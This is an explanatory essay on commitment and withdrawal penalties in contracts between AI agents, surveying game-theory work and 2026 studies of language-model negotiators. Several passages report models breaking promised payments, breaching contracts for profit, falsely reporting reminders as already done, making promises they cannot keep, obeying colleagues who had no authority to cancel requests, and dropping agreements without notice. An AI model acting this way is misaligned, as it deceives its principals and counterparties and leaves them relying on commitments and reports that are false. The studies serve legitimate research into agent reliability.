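Some games added a contract, which the players had up to eight turns to negotiate before anyone moved. One type was a piece of structured data listing the squares that each player would pay for. The program then made the payments automatically, and a player without the chip to pay immediately scored zero. A second type covered the same kind of deal but kept the negotiation itself as the contract, and a separate judge model read it at every turn to decide whether a move was covered. Under the third, a player who reached the goal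 gave its partner an agreed number of points, whether or not the partner got there too. The averages across six models were:

| Agreement | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both finished |
|---|---|---|
| Breakable promises only | 77% | 60% |
| Squares, as structured data | 89% | 79% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 75% | 57% |
| Points, as structured data | 78% | 62% |

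Firm commitments clearly helped in the second row. Without a contract, players failed to honour 32% of the payments they had promised, with rates from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Hold-ups also occurred on some boards, where one player controls the last coloured square before the goal and no longer needs its partner by the time the partner arrives. Such players broke 30% of their promises at that square, but only 21% when a points contract gave them a stake in the partner's success.

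In a second version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot, and the structured contract raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. This suggests that binding terms matter most when one player has to wait for the other to perform, since an immediate swap leaves less for a contract to secure.

But the third row of the table suggests that firmness alone is not enough, because a binding agreement can leave the parties worse off if they rely on it to do more than it does. The program also enforced ordinary-language contracts, and the judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in only 46% of games under these contracts, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with the structured kind. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and neither covered quite enough to reach the goal.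 The players with ordinary-language contracts then made fewer of the extra deals they needed, often reasoning that the contract already covered them.

On the lopsided boards, the structured contract, with its firm terms, raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In the points version, the stronger player could do well by bargaining hard, and "take it or leave it" offers were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points.

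CT-Bench offers little evidence about exits, because none of its contracts had one. Wyse and colleagues leave renegotiation and penalties for defection to future work. Nothing about the board changes after the players sign, so the main reason for wanting an exit never arises. The experiment compares promises that players can break without penalty with terms that nobody can break, and leaves out the interesting cases in between. Wyse and colleagues suspect that precise contracts would do less well in volatile settings where nobody can foresee every outcome. The models all date from 2025 and are well behind today's best, which might negotiate better contracts or find more ways around them.

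### Should threats be as hard to revoke as promises?

Promises should arguably be hard to revoke and threats easy to revoke. The recipient of a promise relies on it and is hurt if it can be easily withdrawn, while the target of a threat benefits from its withdrawal. Agents could then trade with confidence and would have less power to coerce each other.

The distinction between promises and threats is difficult to apply, partly because some threats make promises credible. The carrier's deposit deters a breach only if the bakery will keep the money. A statement can also be both a promise and a threat. When union officials tell their members that they will get $2, they make a promise to the members and a threat to the management. Crawford's result also suggests a risk in making threats only somewhat revocable, since negotiators who expect to be able to back down may threaten more.

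Whether both sides agreed may be a better test than the wording. The carrier accepted the deposit clause, but management never accepted the union's demand for $2. A marketplace for agents could enforce penalties that both sides agreed to and refuse to hold anyone to a demand that one side announced alone. It couldn't stop agents from binding themselves in other ways, such as through their own code.

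*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a related choice for great powers. A state could give AI systems the authority to retaliate against a breach, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose, or it could build the terms of the deal into systems able to damage its own side if it defected. The second arrangement is a better candidate for being irrevocable because it threatens nobody else. In both cases, the other state would struggle to verify that the system worked as described.

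### Deals that fail if either side can leave

Insurance would be worthless if the insurer could withdraw after the house had burned down. Forethought argues that some important agreements about advanced AI have the same structure. Some deals are attractive only while both sides are uncertain how things will turn out. These deals could be lost if humanity puts off lasting agreements until after an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress. Many people think humanity should wait until then because everyone will know more.

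Forethought's main example is a deal between the United States and China to share future resources. Suppose that without a deal one of them ends up with 10,000 units and the other with 1, and that each values every tenfold increase equally. At even odds, going without a deal is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. Meeting both sides' minimum demands would therefore take 200 units, leaving a surplus of 9,800 to share. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90%, the surplus falls to 6,016, and at 99% it is 879. Forethought also shows that if both sides are rational and share the same estimate of the odds, the expected surplus shrinks as they wait, so they should deal early.

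A free right to withdraw would ruin this deal. Once one side's chance of winning passed about 92%, it would prefer the gamble to an even split and would leave. The other side would lose its protection just when it needed it. The stranger's $450 offer to the carrier was different, because it could make the carrier and the bakery better off in total. News about which power is ahead creates no new value in this example and only changes who wants to leave. A clause that lets a party leave for any reason allows useful exits, like those prompted by a better offer, but also destructive ones prompted by news about who is ahead.

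There is still a good argument for waiting, because people may sign away more than they understand. Forethought cites the vouchers for shares of national wealth that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders grew rich.

Forethought considers several limited exits. One is to agree on the first 20 years and negotiate the rest later, much as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible. But whichever side is stronger at the review will get better terms, so both may race to gain strength as the date approaches. Another option is to let a future AI model void a deal that was badly conceived given what the parties could have known when they made it. Such a clause would have to separate bad judgement from bad luck, because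 a party that loses out will regret the deal in either case.

A cap on the stakes avoids that problem. If nobody could commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual share of future resources, they would lose at most that much in a foolish deal, and the deal could remain firm.

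## Withdrawal at an agreed price

Sandholm and Lesser propose a "leveled commitment contract", which either side can leave for any reason by paying the other an agreed penalty. The two sides can choose how firm to make the deal by setting the penalty anywhere from zero, which leaves an agent uncommitted, to an amount so high that it binds the agent completely.

### The terms and the two stages

The contract sets a task, a price and a withdrawal penalty for each side. The contractor (the bakery's agent in the flour deal) pays the price, and the contractee (the carrier's agent) does the task. Once either side pays its penalty, neither owes the task or the price any longer.

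The agents decide whether to sign before either knows what its alternatives will be worth. Each then gets an outside offer for the same task. The contractor learns the lowest price at which someone else would do it, and the contractee learns the most someone else would pay. Each agent then decides whether to pay its penalty and leave, knowing its own offer but not the other's. The model assumes that the two offers are independent, that both agents know the probability of every possible offer, and that each cares only about its average payoff.

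A contingency contract would instead list the events that change or end the deal. Such lists are impractical because the parties can't foresee every event, the combinations of events multiply, and some claims about what happened can't be verified. A penalty avoids these problems, but Sandholm and Lesser concede that a complete list would do better in theory. If the parties could foresee every event and both could verify it, they could specify the best action for each case, whereas a penalty lets some deals continue that should end.

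The penalty also differs from a financial option. The holder pays for an option even without using it, and a basic option gives only one side a way out.

### A deal that no firm price allows

In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, the contractor's outside offer is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so it expects to pay 50 if it signs nothing. The contractee's outside offer is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 110, so it expects to earn 55. No price for a binding contract would suit both, because the contractor would pay at most 50 and the contractee would accept no less than 55.

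Suppose the two agents sign at a price of 52.5, with a withdrawal penalty of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the contractee. The contractee must announce its decision first. If it stays, the contractor can decide without guessing what the contractee will do. The contractor withdraws if its outside offer plus the penalty of 30 is less than 52.5, so there is a 22.5% chance that it receives an offer low enough to withdraw, which is one below 22.5.

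The contractee has a harder decision. Suppose its outside offer is w. If it leaves, it gets w − 20. If it stays, there is a 22.5% chance that the contractor leaves, in which case the contractee takes its outside offer and also collects 30. Otherwise it does the task for 52.5. So it should leave only if

w − 20 > 0.225 × (w + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

which works out at w above about 87.0. An agent that ignored the other side's possible exit would leave at anything above 72.5, the price plus its own penalty. In general, the contractee's threshold is the price plus (b + pa) / (1 − p), where b is its own penalty, a is the contractor's, and p is the chance that the contractor leaves.

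The averages then come out as follows:

| What happens | Chance | Contractor pays | Contractee earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractee leaves | 20.9% | 30.0 | 78.5 |
| Contractee stays, contractor leaves | 17.8% | 41.3 | 73.5 |
| Both stay | 61.3% | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| **Average with the contract** | | **45.8** | **61.7** |
| **Average without it** | | **50.0** | **55.0** |

One side gains 4.2 and the other gains 6.7. The contract protects each of them against poor outside offers while still letting them take most of the very good ones.

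Sandholm and Lesser prove the result more generally. For any binding contract, some contract with penalties is better for both sides on average if the contractor's outside offer might be lower than the contractee's average one, or if the contractee's might be higher than the contractor's average one. The proofs also require a limit on how good the outside offers can get. Extra freedom can hurt two players at once, as in the hidden-label example, but here the players choose the penalties for leaving. If exits would do more harm than good, they can set the penalties so high that nobody leaves.

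### Waiting for the other side to leave

The gap between 72.5 and 87.0 is the loss caused by what Sandholm and Lesser call strategic breach. An agent that wants to leave waits, hoping the other side will leave first, because it would then avoid paying its own penalty and collect the other's.

Suppose the contractee gets an offer of 80 and the contractor one of 40. The contractee could leave with 60, which is more than the 52.5 from the deal. The contractor would also benefit, since it would pay 40 elsewhere and receive 20. But the contractee stays because waiting is worth about 65 on average, and the contractor stays because leaving would cost it 70. They carry out the deal and are together 40 worse off than if they had parted.

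Over all possible offers, waiting earns the contractee about 0.7 more than leaving at 72.5 and costs the contractor about 2.6. The loss is modest compared with the joint gain of nearly 11 from having the contract, but it can grow much larger because a high enough penalty can make an agent arbitrarily reluctant to leave.

The size of the problem also depends on who decides when. Sandholm and Lesser compare taking turns with deciding simultaneously, and they consider two simultaneous rules. If both agents leave at once, either each pays its penalty to the other or neither pays. For a price of 52.5 and penalties of 26.25 for the contractor and 30 for the contractee, their formulas give these results:

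| Rule | Contractor leaves below | Contractee leaves above | Average joint gain over no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent waits strategically | 26.3 | 82.5 | 12.1 |
| Contractee decides first | 26.3 | 102.5 | 8.2 |
| Simultaneous, both pay | 20.5 | 90.2 | 9.9 |
| Simultaneous, neither pays | 19.0 | 88.7 | 9.9 |

When the agents decide simultaneously, a contract can remain in force even though either agent would gain by leaving alone. For example, if the contractor has an outside offer of 23 and the contractee has one of 85, leaving would cut the contractor's cost from 52.5 to 49.25 or raise the contractee's income from 52.5 to 55. Each waits for the other to leave, and together they forgo a gain of 62. If the contractee has to decide first, it still waits, but the contractor then knows the contractee has stayed, so it leaves.

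Taking turns looks worst in the table only because the penalties used there don't suit it. *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) proves that all the rules produce the same average total once the parties choose the best price and penalties for each rule. The parties can also split the gain however they like without shrinking it, if they bargain over the price first and then set the penalties to fit. If they fix the penalties first, some splits shrink the gain. The equivalence fails for agents that dislike risk.

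The choice between rules can then depend on other considerations. The rule under which neither agent pays needs the fewest payments. Taking turns is easier to play well, because the second agent never has to guess what the first will do. It also always has a single stable outcome, while simultaneous decisions can have several. Under any of these rules, the best terms should be calculated with software. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm et al., 1999) gives methods for computing the thresholds, price and penalties, and extends them to contracts among more than two agents.

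If no trusted third party collects the decisions, each agent will want to announce last, since an agent that sees the other leave can claim that it meant to stay. Sandholm and Lesser propose that each agent send its decision encrypted and release the key only after receiving the other's message. One agent still has to release its key first, so the contract should also say what happens if the other then withholds its own.

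### Matching the penalty to the loss

A fixed penalty can also let an agent leave when it shouldn't, because the other agent loses more than the leaving agent gains. In the earlier contract with penalties of 30 and 20, if the contractor gets an offer of 20 and the contractee gets one of only 5, the contractor leaves and saves 2.5. The contractee receives 5 plus the penalty of 30, which is 17.5 less than the contract price.

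Contract law suggests a different way to set the figure. In most legal systems, a party that fails to perform owes expectation damages, which are meant to put the other side in the financial position it would have been in if the contract had gone ahead. According to the theory of efficient breach, this rule is best for society as a whole because a party will then break a contract only if it gains more than the other side loses.

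The flour deal shows why. The stranger offers the carrier $450, which is $150 more than the bakery's $300. If a replacement truck costs the bakery $400, the damages are $100, so the carrier withdraws, pays them, and is still $50 better off. If the replacement costs $500, the damages are $200, so the carrier stays. The rule gives the right result in both cases, whereas a fixed penalty below $150 would make withdrawal profitable even in the second.

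Ponka and Jennings, in *Changing Circumstances and Leveled Commitment*, tested this idea in a simulated market for a service due at a later date. After buyers and sellers made deals, a shock reduced the value of a deal to one side by between 0.1 and 1, on a scale where the best possible service was worth 1 to a buyer. They compared expectation damages with 100 fee rules that ignored the victim's loss, such as flat fees, rising fees and percentages of the price. Expectation damages produced the highest total value for shocks between 0.2 and 0.7. The choice of rule mattered less for smaller shocks, where hardly anyone should withdraw, and for the largest, where everyone should.

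They also tried reliance damages, which cover only what the victim has already spent. When the shock hit buyers, this rule did worse than the best of the 100 at low levels, because it let sound deals collapse. It did better at intermediate levels. When the shock hit sellers, it did badly because buyers in this market had no costs to recover, so sellers could leave without paying.

The victim's loss is hard to establish. In Sandholm and Lesser's model, it depends on an outside offer that only the contractee can see, so the contractee has a reason to exaggerate. Courts make the victim prove its loss, which is too slow and expensive for a $300 delivery. Ponka and Jennings propose that a neutral marketplace charge the withdrawing agent the average loss in similar cases. They grouped deals by price, quality and date of agreement, and tracked how the loss changed with the date of withdrawal. With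 each of the three factors divided into only four bands, their method beat all 100 rival rules for shocks between 0.3 and 0.6. Charging an average also gives the victim a reason to limit its loss, because it keeps whatever it saves.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Ponka and Jennings calculated the averages from 1,000 earlier runs of the same market, while conditions in a real marketplace would change. Their agents never waited for the other side to withdraw first, and an agent whose partner withdrew couldn't look for a replacement deal.

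In the US Federal Communications Commission's auctions of radio spectrum, a bidder could retract a winning bid but had to pay the difference if the item then sold for less. As Sandholm and Lesser point out, this protected the seller but left the bidder to decide without knowing what withdrawal would cost. A fixed penalty lets the bidder know the cost beforehand but may not cover the seller's loss. Charging an average loss, published in advance, is a reasonable compromise.

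### Worse fallbacks and mistaken beliefs

So far, we have assumed that an agent can still take its outside offer if the other side withdraws. Sandholm and Lesser also consider an agent whose guaranteed outside offer expires before the other side decides whether to withdraw, as the bakery's $360 carrier offer does. If the other side then withdraws, the agent has only the penalty payment and a worse fallback. Sandholm and Lesser prove that if this fallback is bad enough, a contract with a withdrawal penalty is no better than a binding one.

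In the flour deal, the condition holds if the bakery's last-minute replacement costs at least as much as the average offer that would tempt the carrier away. If strangers offer $450 and the only other truck on Friday costs $500, every exit leaves the two sides $50 worse off in total. A penalty only shifts that loss between them, so they should make the deal binding. Sandholm and Lesser regard the result as fairly narrow because it requires such a poor fallback, but poor fallbacks are normal for perishable goods and urgent jobs.

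A contractee can also lose by signing if it misjudges the contractor's outside offer. Suppose it turns down a sure 55 to sign at 60, with a penalty of 10 if the contractor leaves and no other fallback. The contractor gains by leaving only if its outside offer is below 50. The contractee believes the offer will lie between 50 and 150, so it expects the contractor to stay. In fact the offer lies between 0 and 100, so the contractor leaves half the time and the contractee averages 35. The contractor, which knew the true range, pays 47.5 on average instead of 50.

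Only the mistaken agent loses in this example. Sandholm and Lesser show that this is always true when only one side's outside offer is uncertain, so an agent with accurate beliefs can ignore what the other side thinks. When both offers are uncertain, one agent's error can also hurt the other. If the carrier's agent overestimates the chance that the bakery will leave, it will wait too long before leaving, and the bakery may miss a cheaper truck and a penalty payment. Each side therefore has to judge the other's beliefs and prospects.

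### Chains of withdrawals

In a busy market, many of these contracts are in force at once, and one withdrawal can make another worthwhile. If the carrier withdraws from its contract with the bakery, the bakery may have to withdraw from its contract to supply rolls to the hotel, and the hotel may then drop a conference that included breakfast.

When leaving a contract is cheap, an agent can take on a job before it has found subcontractors, or offer one job to several carriers at once and pay to leave all but one of the contracts. It can also bid on a rough estimate and do the full calculation only if it wins. Sandholm and Lesser see this as a way for agents with separate interests to search for a good combination of deals, backing out of the ones that don't fit.

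The search can also repeat the same steps indefinitely. The carrier leaves the bakery for a café, the café drops the carrier for a cheaper one, and the carrier returns to the bakery. Voiding an offer after an agent withdraws from it doesn't help much, because the same two agents can sign a new contract with identical terms.

Withdrawal penalties that rise over time can stop agents from endlessly making and leaving contracts. Andersson and Sandholm (1998), in *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents*, found that such loops are prevented when penalties rise with a clock shared by the whole market, but that a local clock can't guarantee this. If the clock restarts with every contract, each new contract begins with a low penalty, so repeating the loop never becomes more expensive.

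*Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000) compares how withdrawal penalties affect a sequence of deals when agents think ahead and when they don't ("myopic" agents). In every setting, the best penalties were low but above zero. The size of the penalty mattered less to the overall result when agents thought ahead. When penalties were low, selfish myopic agents reached a better total outcome, and sooner, than myopic agents built to maximise everyone's welfare.

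### Setting penalties for today's agents

The agents in these studies were simple programs or mathematical idealisations. Agents built on language models can negotiate a penalty in ordinary English, and there is some evidence that negotiating it lowers costs. *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* (An and Lesser, 2011) simulated agents trading tasks under different rules and compared their total costs with the lowest possible. For myopic agents, costs averaged 2.2 times the minimum when they negotiated the penalty together with the price, 2.5 times under the best fixed or percentage rule, and 3.8 times with no penalty. For agents that looked ahead, the figures were 3.1, 3.5 and 3.8. More foresight made the market less efficient, which is discouraging if it carries over to today's more capable agents.

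Language models may not be good enough at this kind of bargaining yet. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) tested pairs of models that negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several weeks, with changing prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. In one highly uncertain version, only three of nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The models rarely wrote clauses for things going wrong unless told to. This supports including a withdrawal penalty by default, since it covers events neither agent thought to mention.

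The models also broke their contracts for extra profit in 16% to 90% of episodes when their partner kept its word, and making the contract easier to satisfy didn't stop them. Direct instructions or institutional incentives lowered the range to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models then earned considerably less. An agreed penalty can be useful even if it doesn't reduce the number of broken deals, because it gives the partner some compensation and deters breaches that gain the agent less than the penalty.

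The marketplace could sensibly start by publishing a default penalty based on average losses for each kind of deal, and let agents bargain over it. The default should rise as delivery approaches, but a smooth rise may miss sudden increases in the loss that withdrawal would cause. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, need stricter liability arrangements than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. By the same reasoning, the carrier's penalty should jump when the bakery turns away its other carrier, provided that the bakery's agent tells the carrier's agent.

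### Agents that cannot pay or can vanish

This assumes that an agent that leaves will pay the penalty. Suppose the contractor in the main example can disappear without paying its penalty of 30. It will now leave for any outside offer below 52.5, which happens more than half the time. If the contractee still expects the penalty, its average falls from 61.7 to 54.2, less than the 55 it would earn without a contract. If it anticipates this and adjusts its own threshold, it still gets only 54.3, so it should refuse to sign. Contractors that would have paid also lose the deal if the contractee can't tell them apart from those that wouldn't.

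An honest agent that is short of money creates the same problem on a smaller scale. A carrier with $40 in its account can pay only $40, even if the contract sets a higher penalty. An agent is more likely to fall short when it leaves several contracts at once. A bakery that signs with ten carriers and intends to leave nine needs enough money for nine penalties, so agents still need to check what they can afford even when each penalty is small.

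The obvious safeguard is to collect the money before anyone can leave, usually as a deposit that an agent can't withdraw just before its failure is discovered. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) describes such a rule for blockchain services. Each provider posts a stake when it joins, and the stake stays locked for a set period after the provider asks for it back. If the provider fails, the program takes part of the stake, and the provider can't work again until it tops up the stake. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI agents could post computing power instead of money, but leaves the detailed design to later work.

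Who receives the penalty also matters. Under *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing economies of AI agents, half of a forfeited stake goes to a common treasury and half to an insurance pool. Paying a third party would weaken the incentive to wait for the other side to leave. If neither agent in the main example could collect the other's penalty, the contractee would leave at about 78 instead of 87. But the party left behind would then depend on the insurance pool for compensation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that the value of deposits and insurance depends on which events they cover, what evidence a claim requires and whether the promised money is available.

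## Who may cancel, release or revive a promise

A carrier can leave the flour deal without the bakery's consent by paying an agreed penalty. To leave without paying, it needs the bakery to release it, so its agent has to know who can speak for the bakery. Suppose a message arrives on Thursday saying, "We won't need the flour after all." The sender might be the bakery's purchasing agent, one of its bakers, or a clerk at the hotel waiting for the rolls. If the carrier's agent accepts a release from someone who had no authority to give it, the bakery has no flour on Friday, but if it ignores a valid release, the carrier drives an unwanted pallet across town.

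### Standing

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, use "standing" to mean the power to release an agent from a particular promise. The creditor has standing, and so does anyone the creditor has named to decide on that promise. The agent's operator can also give it to others through a written policy, much as Singh lets the context group release a debtor. Seniority alone doesn't confer standing, and someone who can cancel one promise may be unable to cancel another.

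An agent could follow a simpler rule, such as obeying whoever spoke last or whoever ranks highest. Both rules go wrong in ordinary situations. Suppose Alice has asked her team's assistant to book a room:

| What happens next | Standing | Last speaker wins | Higher rank wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cancels | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| A colleague whom Alice told to decide cancels | Drop | Drop | Keep |
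| Alice's manager cancels | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Another colleague cancels | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| Alice cancels, then a colleague says to go ahead | Drop | Keep | Drop |

A hint such as "looks like we won't need a room" counts as a release if it comes from someone with standing. A second-hand report that Alice has cancelled is only evidence that she did, so the assistant should ask her. Anyone may point out that the room is closed on Friday, but the assistant should check before it gives up on the booking.

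### Obeying the wrong person and ignoring the right one

Wei and colleagues wrote 1,440 scripted episodes in which an assistant serves a team in a shared chat. A team member asks for something to happen once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. The script supplies the assistant's promise in the same words every time. Someone then cancels, and one or twenty steps later the assistant receives an automated notice that the condition has been met. The assistant knows everyone's job title and manager, and the creditor answers truthfully if the assistant asks. Wei and colleagues used a quarter of the episodes for tuning and report results for six models on the other 1,080.

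An assistant can drop a promise because someone without the authority to cancel it said to, or carry one out after a valid release. An assistant that never dropped a promise would never make the first error, so either error rate means little on its own.

The smaller models tended to act on promises that the creditor had cancelled. Without a written policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the creditor cancelled it directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room a few turns later when the agenda was ready. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague who had no authority to cancel it told the model to. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. The colleague's instruction did not cause all of these failures, since the two models also failed to carry out 31% and 17%, respectively, of the promises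 that nobody had cancelled. This was partly because one type of request left out text the assistant needed.

Five of the six models let a bystander revive a promise. When the creditor cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, these models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs. Most of them usually acted without waiting for the condition, so a casual remark overrode both the creditor and the original terms. The sixth model, gpt-6.1-sol, obeyed the colleague in 8% of runs.

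When a message left room for doubt, gpt-6.1-sol deferred more to managers than to colleagues. It dropped the promise in 86% of runs after a manager's hint and in 22% after a colleague's. It also checked most second-hand reports from colleagues but none from managers. Whether a manager may cancel a subordinate's request is debatable when no policy covers it, and Wei et al. don't count obeying a manager's direct or hinted cancellation as an error in that case.

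### A written rule and a ledger

In half of the episodes, the assistant had a one-paragraph policy stating that only the requester or someone they name may cancel, that managers have no such authority by default, and that the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester. This largely stopped the bigger models from obeying people who had no authority to cancel. It did little for models that acted on cancelled promises, and gpt-6-luna, a smaller OpenAI model, made that error in 49% of runs with the policy, compared with 21% without it.

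To find out what the models were missing, Wei and colleagues showed them a note listing each open promise and its creditor. The note reduced unauthorised releases, but it also increased how often Gemma-4-12B carried out released promises, from 53% of runs to 74%, because it still listed a promise as open after the creditor had released it. When the note also recorded releases, the rate fell to 32%.

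No one keeps such notes for a working assistant, so five of the models got tools to keep their own commitment ledger. The assistant recorded what it had promised, to whom, and any change of status, and it saw the ledger again after every message. With the ledger, Gemma carried out only 4% of released promises. Without the policy, however, it recorded cancellations by people with no standing to cancel as valid in 84% of runs, and so dropped far more promises. With both the ledger and the policy, it accepted such cancellations in 14% of runs.

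The share of runs that each model handled correctly combines the two measures. To count as correct, the assistant also had to tell the creditor when it dropped a promise because of a delegate's cancellation or a true report that the action was impossible.

| Model | Neither | Ledger only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 33% | 44% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 39% | 63% | 73% |
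| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 27% | 35% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 29% | 43% | 49% | 83% |

Agents with both the policy and a ledger did better than those with the policy alone in all five models, but the difference is statistically clear only for gpt-6-luna. Wei and colleagues didn't give gpt-6.1-sol a ledger because it never carried out a released promise. With the policy alone, it handled 81% of runs correctly. Even so, a ledger seems easy enough to include by default, provided that the agent also has a rule about whose statements to record.

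### From a team chat to a deal

Everyone in these chats is a genuine colleague, and the assistant gains nothing by dropping a promise. But when a carrier deals with a bakery, a stranger could impersonate the bakery's agent, so the carrier has to verify the sender's identity as well as their authority. The carrier also has a reason to treat any vague message as a release once someone offers $450 for the Friday slot. The contract can limit both problems by naming who may release each side and through which channel.

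The carrier's owner outranks the carrier's agent and can order it not to send the truck. This order is a withdrawal by the debtor, not a release, so the bakery can claim whatever the contract provides for a withdrawal. An agent that recorded the order as a release would wrongly conclude that the carrier owed nothing.

Reviving a promise is also harder in a deal. Alice can cancel her room and then change her mind because the assistant works for her team, but a carrier that the bakery released on Wednesday may have sold the slot by Thursday. If the bakery could revive the promise alone, the carrier could never safely take other work after a release. The bakery should have to propose the delivery again, and the carrier's agent should have to accept it, as with any new commitment.

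Each side would probably keep its own ledger, and the two ledgers could differ. If the carrier's agent has to send confirmation of every release to an address the bakery chose in advance, the bakery learns of a forged release in time to object.

### Promises that nobody could keep

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that fail before anyone tries to cancel them, because the agent has no means of keeping them. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. Whether a promise is empty depends on the agent's tools and settings when it makes the promise, so an operator can detect an empty promise from a single reply.

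Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for later action, such as reminders, callbacks and monitoring, to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models had no tools, basic tools such as a clock, or the basic tools plus one of three extras: a scheduler, memory that lasts between sessions, or a way to pass requests to human staff.

With no tools and no explanation of what they could do, the smaller models failed in 45.9% of replies. They promised something impossible in 37.2% and falsely reported it as already done in 8.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, but it judged its own replies. The 45.9% figure may be too high, because the automated checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators considered harmless. Correcting for those false alarms still leaves a rate of at least 31.5%. More than half of the requests were templates written for the test, and these drew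 more failures than requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

Giving the models a scheduler cut the failure rate to 14.8%, but they didn't schedule a task for 7.6% of the promises that needed one.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. They told the model in plain sentences when it runs and what it can remember. They gave it a "capability card", which also instructed it to call the right tool or decline. Or they ran the checker on every reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives the change in percentage points, and a wrongful refusal means declining a request that the agent could have met:

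| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Wrongful refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting the reply works best, but this only makes it honest. It no longer promises a reminder, and the user still doesn't get one.

Empty promises are a particular problem for reversible deals because many of the safeguards are promises to act later. The carrier's agent might promise to report any delay of more than ten minutes, or to confirm by Thursday evening whether it will withdraw. It cannot do either if it runs only when another agent contacts it. The bakery's agent should ask for proof that the carrier's agent has scheduled these messages, or schedule its own enquiry.

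### Agreements that negotiators drop without notice

Agents also abandon promises that they could have kept. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of resources. Each could send up to five messages before both chose their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, neither earned anything that round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, all well behind today's best models, played 720 games of four rounds, in every pairing.

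A judge model flagged rounds in which an agent publicly made a specific commitment and then did something materially different without warning its partner or renegotiating. It flagged 17.1% of all rounds and 41.7% of the rounds in which the pair overdrew the pool. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators on a sample of 40 rounds. The labels don't prove that the broken commitments caused the overdrafts, but an overdraft is more likely when an agent takes wood it had promised to leave.

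The agents' private reasoning suggests two reasons why they didn't keep to splits they had proposed. In some rounds, the agent worked out its purchases without referring to its proposal. In others, it won its partner's agreement and then noticed an option that would earn it more. Showing a forgetful agent a ledger when it makes a purchase might help, though Yao and colleagues didn't test this. An agent that knowingly breaks its word for profit is more likely to need a penalty.

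Better information about the partner did little to reduce abandoned agreements. In a further 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen, each agent could see the other's projects from the start. The share of rounds with unresolved misunderstandings about the task or the partner's needs fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but the share with abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

Exchanging messages still helped considerably. In the games with the most conflict, pairs earned 63% of the best possible joint reward when they could exchange messages and 18% when they couldn't. The rules also let an agent change its mind without penalty, as long as it said so before the purchases. A right to withdraw does little to help the other agent if the one withdrawing doesn't give notice.

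### When an agent's word binds its owner

By default, the law generally doesn't let an owner disown what an agent did, even if the agent released someone from a promise by mistake or agreed to a bad deal. Most US states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, which allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

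The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, takes a similar approach for countries that choose to adopt it. Under it, a contract doesn't lose its validity merely because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the law attributes them to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

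These rules cover the whole life of a contract, including changes and termination. So if the bakery's agent mistakenly tells the carrier not to come, the message counts as the bakery's own. The rules don't settle whether the agent had authority to send it, because UNCITRAL leaves the law of agency unchanged. A bakery that wants only its manager to be able to release carriers should therefore say so in the contract.

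### Taking back a mistake

Section 10 of the US act, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* among others, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return or destroy anything received, and have gained no benefit from it. The parties cannot contract out of this rule, but a business can avoid its consequences by adding a confirmation step, which the drafters wanted to encourage.

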